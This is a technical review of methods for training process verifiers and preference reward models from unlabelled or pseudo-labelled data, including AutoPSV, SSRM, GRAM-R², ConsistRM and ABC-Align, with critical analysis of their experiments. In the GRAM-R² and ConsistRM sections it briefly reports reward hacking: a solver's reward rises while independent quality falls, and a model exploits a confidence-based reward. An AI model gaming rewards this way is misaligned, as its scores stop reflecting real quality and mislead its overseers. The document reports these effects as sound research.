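The methods above all use the known answer to each question they train on. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) uses known answers only to train an outcome verifier. The trained verifier can score a partial solution even when the question's answer is unknown, so *AutoPSV* labels each step by the change in score from the step before. The paper then applies this method to 7,000 questions without answers, in an early direct test of whether such questions can improve a verifier. A preliminary version of the paper, *AUTOCV*, describes the same method.

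### Training the outcome verifier

Lu and colleagues first tested whether prompting an existing model could replace training a verifier. They had Mixtral, an open model, write five solutions to each GSM8K test question, then prompted four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to pick the best one. The best combination of model and prompt picked a correct solution for 69.75% of the questions, and a majority vote got 69.06%. Both were well below the 82% of questions for which at least one of the five solutions was correct. Prompting was hardly better than voting, even with models much larger than the verifier they later trained.

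To train the outcome verifier, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GSM8K, sampled dozens of solutions to each training question and marked them against the known answers. A solution with m steps has the label y = 1 if its final answer is right and y = 0 otherwise. Its contribution to the loss is

Σ_(t=1…m) (f(q, S_1:t) − y)²,

where q is the question, S_1:t is the first t steps and f is the verifier's score. Every partial solution has the same target as the complete one, as in FreePRM. But FreePRM treats the copied label as a noisy verdict on the step, while here the score is a forecast of whether the solution will end with the right answer.

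The squared-error loss trains the verifier to forecast whether a partial solution will end correctly. Suppose ten sampled solutions begin with the same step and seven of them reach the right answer. If the verifier scores that step f, the loss is 7(1 − f)² + 3f², which is smallest at f = 0.7. In general, the score that minimises squared error is the average of the targets, and the average of zeros and ones is the proportion of ones. A verifier that minimised the loss perfectly would therefore give each partial solution its probability of ending correctly. Sampling completions and counting the correct ones estimates the same probability, but the verifier produces its estimate in one pass, without the known answer.

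Real verifiers fall short of this ideal. A long partial solution usually occurs only once in the training data, with a single 0 or 1 as its target, so the verifier has to generalise from similar solutions. Some verifiers do this better than others. The trained Mistral verifier picked a correct solution from Mixtral's five for 74.07% of the questions, while one built on the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 did so for 69.37%, about the same as the majority vote. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate verifier scores would make the step labels inaccurate.

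### From scores to step labels

When a solution grows from t steps to t + 1, the relative change in the score is

Δ = [f(q, S_1:t+1) − f(q, S_1:t)] ÷ f(q, S_1:t).

If Δ is above a threshold of −0.5, AutoPSV labels the step correct. Otherwise it labels that step and every later step wrong, regardless of how the score changes afterwards. This first-error rule follows how Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to mark solutions. In the paper's formula, each change belongs to the earlier of the two steps, but in its illustrated example, the change belongs to the step that caused it, which is the only reading that makes sense.

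AutoPSV marks a step as wrong if the verifier's score falls by half or more at that step. Suppose the verifier gives the cookie solution a score of 0.80 after "8 dozen" and 0.30 after "80 cookies". The change is (0.30 − 0.80) ÷ 0.80 = −0.625, so AutoPSV marks the second step and everything after it as wrong. If the score had fallen only to 0.45, the change would have been −0.4375 and the step would have passed.

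*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses a related formula that helps interpret this threshold. It defines S_t as the probability that a solution has not gone wrong by step t, and h_t as the probability that it goes wrong at step t if it was sound until then. So S_t = S_(t−1) × (1 − h_t), and the relative change in S at step t is −h_t. A threshold of −0.5 would then mark a step as wrong if a solution that was sound until then has at least a 50% chance of going wrong there. This interpretation fits AutoPSV's scores only loosely, because they forecast success and such forecasts often rise as less work remains, whereas S_t can never rise.

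Relative changes help with hard questions, where counting completions may label a correct step as wrong. If a verifier's forecast is 0.10 both before and after a step, the change is zero and the step passes, even though the forecast is low.

However, using relative changes causes other errors. A small fluctuation in a low score can trigger the rule, since a fall from 0.10 to 0.04 is a change of −0.6. The rule can also miss a gradual decline from a high score. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.45 and then to 0.25, neither change reaches −0.5, so both steps are labelled correct even though the score has fallen by more than two thirds. The rule also doesn't use the known answer when there is one, so every step of a GSM8K solution with a wrong final answer can be labelled correct.

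### Checking the labels on calculation errors

Before training on these labels, Lu and colleagues tested whether falls in the score coincide with real mistakes. They looked at calculation errors, where the two sides of an equals sign don't match, because a short program can find these without human annotators. A Llama 2 chat model wrote the solutions to questions from the GSM8K training set.

At a threshold of −0.5, 85% of the cases the verifier flagged were real calculation errors (precision), and it flagged 90% of all such errors (recall). At −0.9, precision rose to 94% and recall fell to 80%. AutoPSV used −0.5 because this threshold balanced precision and recall and produced a reasonable mix of positive and negative labels.

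These are good results, but the test was easier than labelling steps on new questions. The verifier had already trained on many solutions to these same questions, marked against their known answers. The test also left out expressions containing unknowns, such as x + 1 + 2 = 4, and errors of reasoning. For example, a solution that adds four batches to two dozen and gets 6 has an error of reasoning but no calculation error, because 4 + 2 = 6.

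AutoPSV can miss a mistaken step, as an example in the paper shows. Randy is 12 and wants to complete 10,000 hours of piano practice before turning 20, practising five days a week with two weeks off each year. The solution divides 10,000 by 20 instead of by the eight years remaining, and gets 500 hours a year. The relative change in the verifier's score is +0.2, so this mistaken step passes. The solution then calculates 500 × 52 as 260. The relative change is −0.6, so this step is labelled wrong. Finally, the solution divides 260 by 52 to get 5 hours a day, which happens to be the right answer.

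AutoPSV correctly identifies this solution as flawed, which checking the final answer could not do. But it places the first error one step too late, so it labels the step with the original mistake as correct. The calculation-error test would still count this example as a success.

The main advantage of AutoPSV is that it needs far less computation than labelling with rollouts. To label a GSM8K solution, it processes 127 tokens on average (the fragments of text that language models read and write), only one more than the solution contains. Labelling with rollouts takes 2,808, because the solver has to write eight completions from each step. For MATH solutions, which are longer and average 16 steps, the figures are 273 and 21,626. Lu and colleagues estimate that labelling 50 solutions to each of 15,000 questions with rollouts would have taken them 10 to 12 days. The comparison excludes training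 the outcome verifier, but that is done only once, however many solutions are labelled.

AutoPSV labels take less compute to produce than rollout labels and were about as useful for selecting solutions. With ten solutions per training question, verifiers trained on AutoPSV labels did better than those trained on rollout labels in four of six comparisons on GSM8K and MATH. The largest difference in either direction was 1.19 percentage points. On Qwen-72B's solutions to MATH problems, both verifiers did worse than a majority vote, with 37.10% for AutoPSV and 36.88% for rollouts, compared with 40.10% for the vote.

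### Adding 7,000 questions without answers

In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues continued training the outcome verifier on the step labels it had produced. They first used GSM8K alone, so every question had a known answer and only the labels changed. They then added solutions to 7,000 generated questions that had no answers, labelled by the same rule. In each case, the verifier chose among five candidate solutions to each GSM8K test question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which it chose a correct solution.

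| Solver that wrote the candidates | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | After relabelling GSM8K | After adding the unanswered questions | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.03 | 61.18 | 61.41 | 63.11 | 69.90 |
| Mixtral | 69.06 | 74.91 | 76.04 | 78.15 | 82.30 |
| Qwen-72B | 81.27 | 84.91 | 85.15 | 86.77 | 91.13 |

Relabelling the answered questions raised accuracy by 0.23, 1.13 and 0.24 percentage points. Adding the unanswered questions raised it by a further 1.70, 2.11 and 1.62 points. The last column shows the highest accuracy any verifier could reach, since a verifier can only choose among the solutions it is given. The unanswered questions closed between a fifth and a third of the remaining gap to that limit, a worthwhile improvement for labels that take so little effort to produce.

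Relabelling might help a little by correcting targets that are too low. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that outcome verifiers tend to be too pessimistic about intermediate steps, because a later mistake can hide that earlier steps were correct. In the cookie solution that treats a dozen as ten, all three steps originally have a target of 0. If AutoPSV finds the error in the second step, the targets become 1, 0 and 0, and the verifier no longer learns to mark down "8 dozen". But the new labels come from a verifier that has already learned from the same solutions, which limits what they can add.

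The 0.23-point gain from relabelling is also close to the size of the noise. Lu and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.1 points, based on repeated random draws of the candidate solutions, but this doesn't cover differences between training runs or the choice of test questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the gain is about three questions. The paper also reports both 60.72% and 61.18% for what appears to be the same outcome verifier on Mistral's solutions, a difference of twice the gain from relabelling.

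The way the step scores are combined can affect accuracy more than the new labels do. Lu and colleagues normally multiply the scores, but using the lowest score instead changed accuracy by +0.45, −1.62 and −0.72 points for the three solvers. Relabelling produced small but fairly consistent gains on four other benchmarks, MATH and three tests of commonsense reasoning. Accuracy rose in ten of twelve comparisons and fell in two, with changes from −1.02 to +2.3 points.

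The gains from unanswered questions are harder to dismiss. They are similar for all three solvers, each equivalent to between 21 and 28 test questions. But all three results come from the same verifier and the same test questions, so they are not independent confirmations. If the verifier's training run happened to go well, all three figures would be higher.

### What could explain the gain

The obvious explanation is that the new questions exposed the verifier to new kinds of problem, and that enough of the labels were right for it to learn from them. In another experiment relevant to this explanation, Lu and colleagues trained a new verifier on the relabelled GSM8K data alone, without first training it on the outcome labels. When choosing among Mistral's candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 59.14% of the questions, compared with 60.72% for the outcome verifier that had produced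 its labels. The figures were 71.39% and 74.07% for Mixtral, and 83.70% and 85.00% for Qwen.

Lu and colleagues emphasise how small these differences are and conclude that the step labels preserve most of what the outcome verifier had learned. This seems fair, since the new verifier still beat the majority vote in all three cases. But the results also show that AutoPSV's labels are worse for choosing solutions than the known answers they replace, because a verifier trained on them did not outperform the outcome verifier. The main experiments showed improvements only when the verifier was trained first on known answers and then on step labels.

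If step labels are slightly worse than outcome labels on familiar questions, the labels themselves are unlikely to be the source of the gain from unanswered questions. The gain may instead come from new question types or from the extra training. Adding 7,000 questions to GSM8K's roughly 7,500 nearly doubles the number of questions, and with a single pass through the data, more solutions mean more updates to the verifier. Further solutions to the original questions might therefore have produced some of the same improvement.

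An audit of the labels on the 7,000 new questions would help to settle this, but the paper and its appendices don't include one. The only direct test of label quality, the one on calculation errors, used questions with known answers. The proportion of steps labelled correctly on the new questions could be quite low without contradicting the results, because a verifier can learn from noisy labels if the errors are scattered. It could also be high on easy questions and low on hard ones, in which case the method would fail where it is most needed. Some generated questions may also be ambiguous or impossible to solve, and AutoPSV would still label the steps of their solutions.

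The experiment also has no control trained on the same number of questions with known answers. If 7,000 more such questions had raised accuracy by 2 points, AutoPSV's labels would be nearly as good as ground truth. If they had raised it by 6, most of the questions' value would have been lost. Lu and colleagues could have addressed both problems by hiding the answers to half of GSM8K and training the outcome verifier on the other half. They could then have labelled the first half with AutoPSV and compared the result with training on the hidden answers. They could also have used those answers to measure how often AutoPSV accepted every step of a wrong solution.

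Without these checks, the experiment shows only that unanswered questions labelled in this way can improve a verifier that is already fairly good. It doesn't show how accurate the labels were or how much each unanswered question helped compared with an answered one. It also doesn't test the case where ground truth is scarce. The outcome verifier learned from thousands of questions with known answers, whereas Kato and colleagues designed their experiments around 200. A verifier trained on 200 questions would give less reliable scores, so its labels would presumably be worse.

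The experiment also covers only one round of labelling, so it can't show whether errors would build up if the improved verifier labelled the questions again. The project's code repository, rookie-joe's *AutoPSV*, lists repeated refinement as part of the method, but the paper reports no results for it. Other researchers would struggle to run the missing tests on the original system, because the repository omits parts of the code for confidentiality and the trained verifier is due to be released later.

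### Later work on changes in confidence

Several later methods judge a step by how much it changes the chance of success, but most of them estimate that chance by sampling completions and comparing them with known answers. *Rewarding Progress* makes the general argument that a step's reward should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the likelihood of a correct answer. Progress differs from correctness, since a line that merely restates the question is correct but makes no progress, and a rule that demanded progress would reject it.

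Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced this choice in *GenPRM*. They wanted to give positive labels to steps that were both correct and helpful, so they divided the success rate after each step by the rate before it. They got poor results when they required a ratio above 1, meaning that every step had to raise the success rate, so they settled on a minimum of 0.8. AutoPSV's threshold of −0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 0.5, so it allows much larger drops. If the success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.45, the ratio would be 0.56, and GenPRM would reject a step that AutoPSV would accept.

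Zhao and colleagues sampled between 32 and 128 completions per step to calculate the ratio, using more for harder questions. They then filtered the labels with a model judge, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had done, but this judge also ran code to check the steps. They removed about 51% of the data because the judge and the ratio disagreed. The disagreements don't show which source was wrong, but they suggest that relative changes alone are far from enough to tell which steps are correct, even when they are based on known answers. This is a concern for AutoPSV, which has no second source of labels and keeps everything.

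*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) applies the same ratio to writing software tests that reveal bugs. It uses eight completions per step and a threshold of 0.9. With eight completions, the largest possible ratio below 1 is 7/8, or 0.875, so a step passes only if the success rate doesn't fall at all. The researchers checked their trained verifier against step labels that people had inspected and corrected, and it was right 77.11% of the time. AutoPSV's labels on its 7,000 questions had no such check.

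*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a model trained only on outcomes can locate errors from changes in its own score. Ordinary preference reward models learn to score only complete responses, and their scores for partial responses are almost meaningless. Given the first halves of two responses, most such models identified the better one about half the time, no better than chance. Nikulkov therefore added two terms to the training loss. One penalises the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other penalises sudden jumps between neighbouring scores. With these terms, the largest model identified the better response from its first half 88.9% of the time.

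The first of Nikulkov's terms closely resembles AutoPSV's objective, except that its target is the model's own final score instead of a known outcome. It also produces the kind of drop in score that AutoPSV looks for. When a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the mistake and partly recovered as later numbers were correct. This recovery is a reason for the first-error rule, which ignores everything after the first large drop.

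For mathematics, Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter version on solutions labelled only by their final answers and used differences between scores to find the first wrong step. It averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 43.2 for the best implicit verifier in the same comparison and 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter verifier trained on step labels. Part of the gap to the larger verifier is due to size, but Nikulkov's model also did much worse on harder problems, scoring 68.9 on GSM8K and 28.3 on Omni-MATH. Changes in confidence therefore seem to locate errors reasonably well in grade-school problems, where Lu and colleagues tested them, but poorly in olympiad problems.

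These scores don't apply directly to AutoPSV, which uses a different loss and a fixed relative threshold. They also depend on how the test is run, since other researchers reported scores between about 24 and 31 for implicit verifiers. Still, Nikulkov acknowledges that an intermediate score predicts the outcome rather than the quality of the steps so far. AutoPSV and labels from completions share this limitation.

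Zhang, Shan and colleagues also found that an outcome verifier's scores fluctuate from step to step and correspond poorly to whether the steps are correct. If a fluctuation halved the score at a correct step, AutoPSV would label that step wrong and, because of the first-error rule, the rest of the solution as well. Zhang, Shan and colleagues avoid the fluctuations by training their verifier on the position of the first error as well as on the outcome, which requires the step labels that AutoPSV was designed to replace. Their verifier reached 56.6% in best-of-32 selection on 500 MATH problems with a 3-billion-parameter base model, compared with 51.8% for an outcome verifier trained on the same solutions.

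Lu and colleagues could not have noticed such errors from their selection results alone. *SAPO* (2026) compared several kinds of step verifier based on the same small model and found that they became steadily better at judging steps without a matching improvement in best-of-N accuracy. AutoPSV's gains of about 2 points are therefore only weak evidence that it learned to judge steps. ProcessBench, which would have tested this directly, appeared after the first version of the AutoPSV paper.

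*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer method, TIPS, that gets step labels from outcome labels without using changes in confidence. The verifier is a language model that reasons about a solution in writing, then gives a verdict on each step and finally predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards it only for the final prediction. The idea is that if predicting the outcome requires following the steps carefully, training should favour reasoning that does so, and the step verdicts should improve too. However, if the verifier finds another way to predict outcomes, it could still judge steps badly.

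TIPS needs a known outcome for every solution it trains on. Once trained, it could label steps on unanswered questions, as AutoPSV does. It would also give written reasons that a person could check, but it would have to generate far more text per solution than AutoPSV. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* classifies AutoPSV as dependent on ground truth because its outcome verifier was trained on known answers.

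## Self-training a preference reward model on unlabelled comparisons

AutoPSV works on questions that have a correct answer, even if nobody has supplied it. For a preference reward model, the ground truth is a person's choice between two responses. A solver can easily produce unlabelled comparisons by writing two responses to any prompt, but paying people to label them is expensive. Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM) is a method by He and colleagues for training a preference reward model on unlabelled comparisons. It adds little to the basic self-training loop, so it is a good test of what the loop achieves by itself.

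### Three rounds of pseudo-labels

For a prompt x and two responses, a₁ and a₂, supervised training minimises

−E[log π(y | x, a₁, a₂)],

where y is the letter (A or B) of the preferred response, π is the probability the model gives it and E is the average over the training set. If the label is A and the model gives A a probability of 0.6, the loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51. At a probability of 0.8 it is 0.22.

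SSRM keeps an unlabelled comparison if the model gives one of the two letters a probability of at least 0.8. That letter becomes a hard pseudo-label, so even a verdict with a probability of 0.8 is treated as certain, and training pushes its probability towards 1. A soft label of 0.8 would leave the model that produced it unchanged, because the loss would already be at its minimum.

SSRM runs the loop for three rounds. Each round relabels the whole pool, so a comparison that fails the threshold at first can pass it later. Each round restarts training from the original language model, because He et al. expected several passes over the same data to cause overfitting.

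He and colleagues use a threshold because, they warn, keeping every pseudo-label would leave the model no better than before. They cite a textbook for this claim and did not train a version without the threshold. With a threshold, the model is retrained only on the confident pseudo-labels and has to generalise from them to the discarded comparisons, which it may then judge differently.

### Results on RewardBench

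The main experiments used 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. All the comparisons were labelled, but He and colleagues hid most of the labels. Llama3-8B started with 43,750 labels and the smaller Gemma-2B with 175,000. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response. The table gives the average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories, where guessing would score 50.

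| Stage | Llama3-8B: pseudo-labels kept | Llama3-8B: accuracy | Gemma-2B: pseudo-labels kept | Gemma-2B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels only | 0 | 68.83 | 0 | 52.44 |
| Round 1 | 51,000 | 78.98 | 135,000 | 55.34 |
| Round 2 | 247,000 | 82.78 | 231,000 | 62.24 |
| Round 3 | 308,000 | 84.19 | 228,000 | 62.54 |
| All labels revealed | 0 | 86.21 | 0 | 65.76 |

Self-training raised Llama's score from 68.83 with partly labelled data to 84.19, closing 88% of the gap to the 86.21 it scored with fully labelled data. For Gemma, self-training closed 76% of the gap. He and colleagues also trained Llama on 175,000 original labels without self-training, and it scored 83.72. Self-training from a quarter as many labels did slightly better, so on this benchmark the pseudo-labels helped about as much as 131,000 additional real labels.

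The gain was so large partly because of the starting point. With 175,000 labels, Llama was already within 2.5 points of its fully labelled score, so He and colleagues gave it fewer to leave more room for improvement. The smaller number is still fairly large, at more than 200 times the 200 labels that Kato and colleagues planned for and almost six times the number of training problems in GSM8K. He and colleagues warn that with scarce labels, the first model may be too inaccurate to label the rest.

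He and colleagues also tested whether the better reward model produced a better solver. They labelled the same comparisons with the initial and the final Gemma reward models, and used each set of labels for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a solver on comparisons without a separate reward score. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the responses, the solver scored 1.41 before this training, 1.76 with the initial model's labels and 2.29 with the final model's. The reward model's improvement carried over to the solver, although language-model judges have biases, including a tendency to favour long responses.

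### Losses within the averages

The third reward model, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters. Its developers had already trained it to predict preferences, so He and colleagues gave it no labels and trained it only on its own confident predictions, using a different dataset. Its average accuracy rose from 58.03 to 70.12. The table compares each model's accuracy before the first round of self-training and after the third.

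| RewardBench category | PairRM before | PairRM after | Gemma-2B before | Gemma-2B after | Llama3-8B before | Llama3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.22 | 91.51 | 90.78 | 94.41 | 96.09 | 98.32 |
| Hard chat | 53.29 | 42.98 | 35.96 | 35.65 | 40.79 | 59.21 |
| Safety | 39.80 | 88.91 | 31.38 | 53.79 | 62.37 | 85.68 |
| Reasoning | 48.80 | 57.09 | 51.61 | 66.33 | 76.11 | 93.57 |

PairRM's score on hard chat comparisons fell by 10 points, from slightly better than guessing to clearly worse. Its safety score rose by 49 points, which accounts for the whole improvement in its average. Its mean accuracy over the other three categories fell from 64.1 to 63.9. The average would have misled anyone choosing a reward model for ordinary conversation.

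He and colleagues attribute the losses on hard chat to response length. The preferred response tends to be longer in ordinary chat and shorter in hard chat, so a model that learns to favour long responses improves on ordinary chat and gets worse on hard chat. They suggest that small models have less capacity to learn when a longer or shorter response is better, which would explain why Llama improved on both.

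Such a bias can come from the original labels. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in preference models to patterns in their training data. Gemma's results fit this explanation. Its hard chat score was 50.00 before any training and fell to 35.96 after training on the 175,000 original labels. Self-training left it almost unchanged, and training with all the labels revealed raised it only to 37.50.

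The confidence threshold could strengthen a length bias even if every retained label were correct. Suppose that evidence about quality shifts the log-odds of a verdict by 1.5 towards the better response, and that length shifts them by 0.5 towards the longer one. If the better response is also longer, the log-odds in its favour are 2.0 and the probability is 0.88, so SSRM keeps the comparison. If the better response is shorter, the log-odds are 1.0 and the probability is 0.73, so SSRM discards the comparison. The better response is then the longer one in every retained comparison, so the retrained model can't learn from these comparisons whether to reward quality or length.

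Original labels counteract this because they include comparisons in which the shorter response won. PairRM had none in its training set, and it was the only model whose hard chat score fell substantially during self-training. However, He and colleagues did not compare the lengths of retained and discarded responses, so this explanation is a conjecture.

Self-training doesn't always strengthen what a model already does. Llama's hard chat score fell from 53.29 to 40.79 when it trained on its 43,750 original labels, then rose to 59.21 during self-training. PairRM's safety score is harder to explain. He et al. suggest that the unlabelled data filled a gap in PairRM's earlier training, but this doesn't explain how a model that got 60% of safety comparisons wrong could label such data correctly. Its high-confidence predictions may have been much more accurate than the rest.

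The direction of the length bias also varies from model to model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests on GSM8K in which reward models chose between a correct and an incorrect solution, after a language model had rewritten some solutions to be two to three times longer. DeBERTa, a small reward model, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. Skywork-Qwen-8B, a larger one, had the opposite bias, at 71.0% and 84.9% respectively. Penalising long responses for every model would therefore help the first model and harm the second.

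He and colleagues checked whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. After supervised training, most of Gemma's probabilities were close to 0.5, and its accuracy was higher than its confidence. After three rounds, its probabilities were higher and also closer to its accuracy. This is good evidence that the model had not just become more certain of its mistakes. But the result is an average over all comparisons, so the model could still be overconfident about long responses.

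*PerSPL* (2026), a newer method for learning individual users' preferences, gives the known labels more influence. It adjusts the model's confidence using only labelled comparisons, so confident pseudo-labels cannot reinforce one another. It also gives labelled comparisons a fixed share of the training loss. In the last round of SSRM with Llama, by contrast, pseudo-labels outnumbered original labels seven to one.

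### Adding written reasons

An SSRM pseudo-label is a single letter and doesn't explain why one response is better. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to write a rationale before its verdict. Few datasets contain rationales, so they first train a separate "preference-proving" model to write them. This model takes a prompt, two responses and the letter of the preferred response, and writes a justification for the choice. It learns from 40,500 comparisons with human explanations.

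For each of a million labelled comparisons without explanations, the preference-proving model writes four candidate rationales. GRAM-R² keeps the one with the highest value of

−log π(z | s, l) ÷ log π(z),

where z is the rationale, s is the comparison, l is its label and π is the probability under the preference-proving model. A rationale with a log probability of −40 given the comparison and −80 without it scores −0.5. A generic one, with −30 and −33, scores −0.91. The rule therefore favours rationales that are specific to the two responses.

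The reward model trains on these examples, then goes through three rounds of self-training. In each round it labels 750,000 new comparisons from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, by majority vote over several runs. GRAM-R² removes badly formatted outputs and keeps the 500,000 most confident labels. The preference-proving model then writes a rationale for each label, and further rules remove rationales that are too long, malformed or missing required parts.

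These rules check the form of a rationale but not whether its argument is sound. The preference-proving model also has to justify whichever label it receives. If the reward model wrongly prefers a long, repetitive response, the preference-proving model may praise its thoroughness, and the next reward model will learn both the wrong verdict and a plausible reason for it. The vote and the confidence filter have to prevent this, but a bias that affects every run would pass both.

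The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and ignore style. A model trained on the same million labels without rationales or unlabelled data scored 79.2%. The gains were 7.6 to 8.7 points in mathematics, code and safety, but only 1.2 in chat, where preferences depend most on taste.

The unlabelled comparisons account for only part of this improvement. Self-training on the same pseudo-labels without rationales reached 80.4%, 1.2 points above the model without unlabelled data. Self-training with rationales but without the million labelled comparisons reached 82.6%. Wang, Mu and colleagues indicate that the million labels contributed more than the unlabelled data, which suggests that the unlabelled data added at most about three points to the full system. GRAM-R² also benefited from human explanations and a 14-billion-parameter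 model that wrote rationales, both of which the baseline lacked.

In one experiment, Wang, Mu and colleagues tested more directly than SSRM does whether discarding pseudo-labels helps. Keeping 500,000 pseudo-labels per round gave better results than keeping 300,000 or 700,000. They attribute the lower score of the largest set, which included nearly all the comparisons, to errors among the less confident labels. The smallest set left the model with too little to learn from.

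GRAM-R² also worked better as a reward model for training a solver. With the baseline reward models, the solver's reward kept rising while its score from an independent preference model soon began to fall, a sign of reward hacking. With GRAM-R², both kept rising. This solver won 15.62% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, compared with 11.62% for a solver trained with the baseline that had the same labels. After correcting for length, the figures were 13.80% and 10.24%, so longer responses explain little of the advantage.

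### Carrying verdicts from one round to the next

GRAM-R² starts with a million labels. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, try to train a reward model without any, using the consistency of its verdicts over time. The model judges each comparison eight times, writing a critique before each verdict. A verdict is −1 if it prefers the first response and +1 if it prefers the second. The pseudo-label in round n is

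ŷₙ = sign(mean of the eight current verdicts + mean of the earlier pseudo-labels).

Suppose six of the eight verdicts favour the first response, which gives a current mean of −0.5. If the three earlier pseudo-labels were +1, +1 and −1, their mean is 0.33, so the two means add up to −0.17 and the new label is −1. If all three were +1, the sum is 0.5 and the label stays +1. If the sum is zero, the label is 0 and the comparison gives no reward in that round.

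Otherwise, reinforcement learning gives each verdict a reward of +1 for matching the pseudo-label and −1 for contradicting it. A matching verdict gets a further 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the other critiques. When Liang, Liu and colleagues instead rewarded the model's confidence in the words of its critique, average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 68.2% to 65.4%. They suspect reward hacking.

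With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ConsistRM raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%. Reinforcement learning with human labels reached 72.5%, and a method using only the current majority vote reached 71.7%. Without the earlier pseudo-labels, ConsistRM scored 70.4%, slightly below the model before training.

Surprisingly, self-made labels did better than human ones, but ConsistRM also had the extra reward for critiques. Without that reward, it scored 72.2%, about the same as with human labels. Human preferences are also noisy, so some pseudo-labels that disagree with them may be reasonable. When Liang and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels that conflicted with human choices, average accuracy fell only from 73.5% to 73.3%.

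The rule for combining verdicts weights the first label heavily. If that label is +1, the mean of earlier labels in the next round is also +1, and eight verdicts of −1 would only bring the total to 0. A wrong first label can be reversed only after a round in which all eight verdicts contradict it. Even so, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80.25% to 91.50% over 320 training steps. Part of the increase may come from wrong labels that cancelled to 0 and no longer counted.

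ConsistRM does not entirely avoid human labels either. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every comparison on which all eight verdicts agreed with the human choice, which left about 12,000 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Someone without human labels could remove all the unanimous comparisons, but could not tell which ones the model got right. So even if the reward never uses the labels directly, they help identify the comparisons the model still needs to learn.

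Consistency helps with biases that make verdicts vary. A model with position bias changes its verdict when the two responses swap places. On JudgeBench, which required a correct verdict in both orders, training with ConsistRM raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 50.0% to 56.1%, while training with human labels raised it to 51.1%. But a preference for long responses can produce the same verdict in every rollout, in either order and in every round, in which case agreement would make the wrong label look more reliable.

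### Correcting the pseudo-labels with human ones

Human labels can reveal a consistent bias, because they show how the model's verdicts differ from people's on the same comparisons. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 52 of 100 labelled comparisons, while the model prefers it in 65. On 10,000 unlabelled comparisons, the model prefers the longer response 66% of the time. The model overstates the figure by 13 points on the labelled set, so a better estimate of how often people would prefer the longer response in the unlabelled comparisons is 53%. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that makes this kind of correction, using a few reliable labels to adjust an estimate based on many unreliable ones.

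Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply it to training. The quantity to correct is then the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in the model's parameters that would reduce the loss. They call the model that supplies the pseudo-labels the teacher. Each training step uses three gradients:

- h, from human labels on a labelled batch
- p, from the teacher's labels on the same batch
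- u, from the teacher's labels on a larger unlabelled batch

The earlier prediction-powered method, PP-SSL, updates the model with h + λ(u − p), where λ is between 0 and 1. Both u and p contain the teacher's bias, so it cancels on average. However, h varies a lot from step to step because it comes from a small batch, and adding more unlabelled comparisons cannot reduce this noise below a certain level. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues cite a related proof about evaluation, which shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

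ABC-Align gets around the limit by accepting some bias. Its estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = a·h + b·u + (1 − a − b)·p.

With a = 1 this is the prediction-powered method, and with a = 0 and b = 1 it uses only the teacher's labels on the unlabelled batch. The remaining bias is (1 − a)B, where B is the difference between the average gradient from the teacher's labels and the one from human labels. If unlabelled comparisons are plentiful, the value of a that minimises the expected squared error is

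a = B² ÷ (B² + S/n),

where n is the number of comparisons in the labelled batch and S is the part of the variation in h that the teacher's labels cannot predict. The reward-model experiments used n = 16. If S = 1, then S/n is 0.0625. A teacher with a bias of 0.05 gives a = 0.04, so the update relies almost entirely on pseudo-labels. A bias of 1 gives a = 0.94. In between, a bias of 0.25 gives a = 0.5 and leaves half of the bias in the update, in return for halving the expected squared error of the best unbiased estimate.

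B and S are unknown in advance, so ABC-Align splits each labelled batch into halves, compares them to estimate the effect of the bias, and adjusts a and b after every step. The human labels are therefore used both for training and for measuring the teacher throughout.

In the main test, Frankel and colleagues used a dataset of about 80,000 comparisons and trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter model. They kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the human labels (roughly 780, 3,900 or 7,800 comparisons). For the rest, they simulated a teacher by randomly flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the human labels. ABC-Align was the most accurate method in all nine combinations, generally 3 to 7 points ahead of both PP-SSL and simple pooling of human and teacher labels.

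With 1% of the labels and 20% flipped, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on held-out comparisons, against 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone. With 1% of the labels and 5% flipped, it did better than training on 10% of the human labels without a teacher. At 5% of the labels and 10% flipped, the resulting model scored 69.2% on RewardBench, against 67.0% for PP-SSL, 64.8% for pooling and 61.1% for human labels alone.

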